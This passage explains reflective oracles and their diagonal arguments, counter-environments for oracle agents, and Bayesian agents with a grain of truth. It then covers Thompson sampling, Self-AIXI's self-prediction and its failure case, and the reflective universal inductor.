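Each halting oracle in the hierarchy answers questions about programs that lack that oracle, so every level has its own diagonal sequence. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced *reflective oracles*, which answer questions about programs that may query the same oracle.

A query consists of a program $T$ that outputs 0 or 1, an input $x$, and a fraction $p$. It asks whether $T$ outputs 1 on input $x$ with probability greater than $p$. Write $\lambda^O_T(1\mid x)$ for this probability when $T$ has access to the oracle $O$, and $O(T,x,p)$ for the probability that the oracle answers yes. The oracle is reflective if, for every query,

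$$\lambda^O_T(1\mid x) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=1, \qquad \lambda^O_T(0\mid x) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=0 .$$

If $T$ always halts, the second condition requires the oracle to answer no whenever the probability of a 1 is below $p$. When that probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random, with a new random draw for each query.

Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never halts. The oracle must answer yes for $p$ below 0.3 and no for $p$ above 0.5, but it may give either answer in between. Wyeth and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires a single cutoff below which the oracle answers yes and above which it answers no. The cutoff serves as the program's completed probability of outputting 1, and a program can find it to any precision by binary search. Every program in a list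 of all programs therefore yields proper probabilities, even if it sometimes never halts.

### The program that contradicts the oracle

Stephen Kleene proved that a program can obtain its own source code. So there is a program $T$ that queries the oracle about whether $T$ outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

Let $a$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes. The program then outputs 1 with probability $1-a$.

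- If $a < 1/2$, the program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, so the oracle must always answer yes, which makes $a = 1$.
- If $a > 1/2$, the program outputs 1 with probability below 1/2, so the oracle must always answer no, which makes $a = 0$.
- If $a = 1/2$, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle may answer at random.

Only the last case is consistent, so every reflective oracle answers this query like a fair coin.

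The same thing happens to Cantor's construction. Let $T_1, T_2, \dots$ be all the programs with access to the oracle, and let $D$ be the program that, at step $t$, queries whether $T_t$ is more likely to output 1 than 0 and outputs the opposite. Since $D$ also uses only the oracle, it is some $T_n$ on the list. At step $n$ it queries the oracle about itself, so it outputs a fair coin toss instead of contradicting its own entry.

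Wyeth and colleagues use $D$ to explain why Nachbar's theorem doesn't rule out the class of policies computable with a reflective oracle. Every deterministic policy in the class is some $T_t$, and at step $t$ it takes an action that $D$ never takes at that step. No deterministic policy in the class can therefore replace $D$, so the class lacks purity. Foster and Young's argument fails for other reasons. The class is countable, so it can't include every real-valued change to the rewards, and the oracle's answers about programs that stall aren't fixed, so they can make the values of two actions exactly equal.

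### The counter-environment with an oracle

None of these papers works through the counter-environment for an agent with a reflective oracle, but the result follows from the definition. The environment makes a single query about the agent $\pi$:

```
oracle-counter-environment(history, action):
    answer = O(does π play up after this history with probability > 1/2?)
    target = down if answer is yes, otherwise up
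    if action = target:
        return reward 1
    else:
        return reward 0
```

After a given history, let $p$ be the probability that $\pi$ plays up and $a$ the probability that the oracle answers yes. Up then pays with probability $1-a$, and down pays with probability $a$. Suppose that $\pi$ always halts, that the discount gives every step some weight, and that $\pi$ is optimal in this environment at every history. Then $a$ must be 1/2 at every history:

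1. The agent never expects more than 1/2 from a step. If $p > 1/2$, the oracle answers yes, only down pays, and the agent expects $1-p$. If $p < 1/2$, only up pays, and it expects $p$. If $p = 1/2$, it expects 1/2 whatever $a$ is. Its value is therefore at most 1/2.
2. A player who always takes the action more likely to pay expects the larger of $a$ and $1-a$, which is at least 1/2. The best achievable value is therefore at least 1/2.
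3. Since $\pi$ is optimal, both values are exactly 1/2 at every history.
4. If $a$ were not 1/2 after some history, one action would pay with probability above 1/2 there. Taking it, then continuing as in step 2, would be worth more than 1/2, which contradicts step 3.

Each action is therefore rewarded with probability 1/2 at every step, whichever agent is playing. The agent must also play up with probability 1/2, because otherwise the oracle could not answer at random.

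The contradictory program is an agent of this kind. On each history, it makes the same query as the environment and plays the action that the environment would reward if it received the same answer. This single query replaces the simulation, which never ended for a computable agent. But the agent and the environment receive independent random answers, so the agent learns nothing about which action the environment will reward this time.

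The agent earns no more than an ordinary coin-tossing agent. What changes is how much anyone else can earn:

| Agent π in its oracle counter-environment | Probability that the oracle answers yes | Reward of π per step | Best possible reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always plays up | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Plays up with probability 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Tosses an ordinary fair coin | depends on the oracle | 0.5 | between 0.5 and 1 |
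| Plays optimally, using the oracle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An ordinary fair coin isn't enough because its probability is 1/2 whatever the oracle answers. Some reflective oracles always answer no to the query about the coin. The environment then becomes up-world, where another player can earn every reward. The oracle has to answer at random only when a fixed answer would change what the agent does.

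Changing the threshold doesn't avoid this. Suppose the environment asks the oracle whether the agent plays up with probability above 0.4, and the agent maximizes only its next reward. If yes were the more likely answer, down would be rewarded more often, so the agent would certainly play down and the oracle would have to answer no. If no were more likely, the agent would certainly play up and the oracle would have to answer yes. Both answers must therefore again be equally likely, and the agent plays up with probability exactly 0.4. An environment with the oracle can also estimate the agent's probabilities by binary search, but the result may be random if a query's threshold equals the exact probability.

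### From one environment to a whole class

The contradictory program does well only in its own counter-environment. In up-world, it tosses a coin forever and earns half the rewards. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* constructs learning agents for the class of all environments that a program with a fixed reflective oracle can compute. This class includes every computable environment.

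The class contains its own Bayesian mixture. This approach failed with Solomonoff and Levin's semimeasures because the next symbol's probability is a ratio that no program can approximate from below. With a reflective oracle, a program can compute the denominator to any precision by binary search, because the oracle has already completed the mixture's probabilities for the shorter history. The program can then approximate the ratio from below by approximating the numerator from below, and the oracle assigns any missing probability.

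It also contains an optimal policy for each environment in the class. A program with the oracle can estimate the values of both actions, but estimates alone can't settle a tie. The optimal policy instead uses a second program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(V^*(h,\text{up}) - V^*(h,\text{down}) + 1\big)$$

and queries the oracle about whether this is above 1/2. If up is worth 0.6 and down 0.5999, the probability is 0.50005, so the oracle must answer yes and the agent plays up. In a tie, the answer may be random, but then either action is optimal. Applied to the mixture, this method gives a Bayes-optimal policy that is computable with the oracle. Other agents can therefore include this policy in their hypotheses, and it can include them.

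The zero-weight theorem covers only deterministic agents. This agent can randomise, so the theorem does not exclude the agent's oracle counter-environment from its prior.

A grain of truth doesn't guarantee good play. The 2016 paper gives an example in which two Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing the game. One repeats up, up, down and the other always plays up, so the first wins 2/3 of the rounds and the second wins 1/3. Either could win every round by adapting to the other. But with suitable dogmatic priors, each expects disaster if it changes its policy, so both keep the policies they have.

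*Thompson sampling*, in which the agent acts on an environment drawn at random from the posterior, avoids this. The agent's expected shortfall then tends to zero in every environment of the class. The first two steps of the proof above show that, in the agent's own oracle counter-environment, its value is never above 1/2 and the best achievable value is never below 1/2. Since the expected gap between them tends to zero, both tend to 1/2 on average. If several such agents play a game unknown to them, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response tends to 1.

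### The price: no reflective oracle is computable

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano used a fixed-point theorem to prove that reflective oracles exist, but the theorem gives no way to find one. The 2016 paper describes a search that converges to one. At stage $k$, the search considers sets of answers to the first $k$ queries, with probabilities restricted to multiples of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs in these queries for $k$ steps and rejects any set that conflicts with their outputs. If a set passes, the search tries to extend it at the next stage; if no extension passes, it goes back and tries another set. Each stage has only finitely many sets, so the answer to each query converges and the resulting oracle is limit computable.

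No reflective oracle is computable, by another diagonal argument. Suppose a program could compute the oracle's answer probabilities to any precision. Instead of querying the oracle, the contradictory program could then compute the probability that the oracle answers yes about it, to within 1/3. It would output 0 if the estimate was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. This program uses no random answers, so its output is certain, and the oracle must answer yes or no with certainty. An estimate within 1/3 distinguishes these two cases, so the program outputs the opposite of what the oracle's answer implies, which is a contradiction. Avoiding the contradiction therefore depends on the program receiving a random answer without being able to compute its probability.

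Reflective oracles can't solve the halting problem either. If they could, a program could use the limit-computable oracle to decide halting, use those decisions to compute that same oracle's probabilities, and contradict it as before.

With the limit-computable oracle, the Thompson sampling agent is also limit computable. But any program that stops the search in order to act is a computable policy, so it has a computable counter-environment. That environment therefore belongs to the ideal agent's class, and the ideal agent would learn to earn nearly every reward in it.

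### Corrections and extensions

Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 paper's three authors, found that the paper had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. It suggested that reflective oracles meet the conditions of the 1993 theorem but did not construct the required class of policies or give a proof. It also claimed that each player must know the others are Bayesian, but this knowledge is unnecessary.

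The newer paper constructs a policy in the class that dominates every other policy in it, as a mixture dominates its components. Each player can use this policy as a prior over what an opponent will do. If all players know the repeated game and act Bayes-optimally on such priors, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the next round end up choosing each side about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayes-optimal player always has a deterministic policy that is just as good. With reflective oracles, however, that policy may lie outside the class.

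For unknown games, Wyeth and colleagues also require that the prior weights add up to 1 and that a program with the oracle can compute them to any precision, because Thompson sampling has to draw an environment from the prior. The draw may never finish with weights like AIXI's, which a program can only approximate from below and which may add up to less than 1. Wyeth and colleagues also extend reflective oracles to more than two symbols, which allows players to have different sets of actions.

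The assumption that all players use the same oracle is hard to justify outside mathematics. Reflective oracles can give different answers about ties and about programs that stall. Wyeth and colleagues see no good reason why separate agents would share an oracle, though they speculate that members of a common culture might come close. The assumption is easier to accept for a single agent that uses one oracle to predict both its environment and itself.

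### Agents that predict themselves

*Self-Predictive Universal AI*, a 2023 paper by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, proposed such an agent, called Self-AIXI. AIXI plans by searching through all its possible future actions. Self-AIXI instead uses a second mixture, over policies, to predict its own future actions from its past ones. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will then act as predicted. In tests on five small problems, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI on three and equally well on the other two.

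Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's under two main assumptions, one of which is that Self-AIXI's own policy belongs to the class of policies in its self-model. They leave open which interesting classes satisfy this assumption. Adding the policy to the class may not work, because this changes the self-model, which can change the policy. Wyeth and colleagues show that the policies computable with a reflective oracle form a suitable class.

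The other assumption, which Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy", is roughly that an atypical action does not lead to situations where the agent's self-model is much further from optimal. They conjectured that it holds except for some exotic classes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves this by using a dogmatic prior to construct a counterexample for every agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead, including Self-AIXI, which plans one step ahead. The counterexample holds even if the agent has a grain of truth.

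For example, suppose going up always gives a reward of 1/2. A first down gives 0, but a second down in a row gives 1, as does every action after it. Each reward again counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Going down twice is worth 0.9, so AIXI would do it if it knew the environment. Self-AIXI uses its self-model to predict what it would do after a first down. If the self-model gives a second down probability $q$ and otherwise predicts up forever, a first down is worth $0.45(1+q)$. This is less than 1/2 if $q$ is below 1/9, so the agent keeps going up. After a first down it would in fact go down again, because that would give a reward of 1 forever, but it never takes the first down and so never corrects its self-model.

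*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* avoids the problem by using agents that plan further ahead as time passes. Like joint AIXI, these agents use one mixture to predict both their own actions and their observations. Unlike joint AIXI's hypothesis class, theirs also contains the combined process of the agent and its environment, if they have a suitable oracle.

The paper shows that reflective oracles can serve this purpose, but it also proposes an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*. This is a universal mixture over programs that can query an oracle about the mixture's own predictions. Each query specifies a history, a possible next bit and a fraction $p$, and the oracle answers whether the mixture gives that bit a probability above $p$. As before, the oracle may answer at random only if the probability is exactly $p$. The mixture leaves out any probability lost to programs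 that stall, whereas a reflective oracle has to assign it to 0 or 1 arbitrarily. However, all agents that use the oracle must share one prior, and each program must fix a limit on its queries for the next bit before making any of them. An agent can therefore only approximate the best plan over a finite number of steps, though it can increase the number of steps and the accuracy over time.

The inductor also changes the outcome of Putnam's argument against predictors. Suppose a program queries whether the mixture gives the next bit a probability above 1/2 of being 1, and outputs the opposite. The program needs one query per bit, so it belongs to the class, and the mixture's predictions must converge to the program's probabilities. If the mixture gave 1 a probability above 1/2, the program would certainly output 0, and if the probability were below 1/2, it would certainly output 1. Either way,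 the prediction would be wrong by more than 1/2. Errors this large can't continue forever, so with probability 1 the mixture eventually gives 1 a probability of exactly 1/2 at every step, and the program's output becomes ever closer to a series of fair coin tosses.
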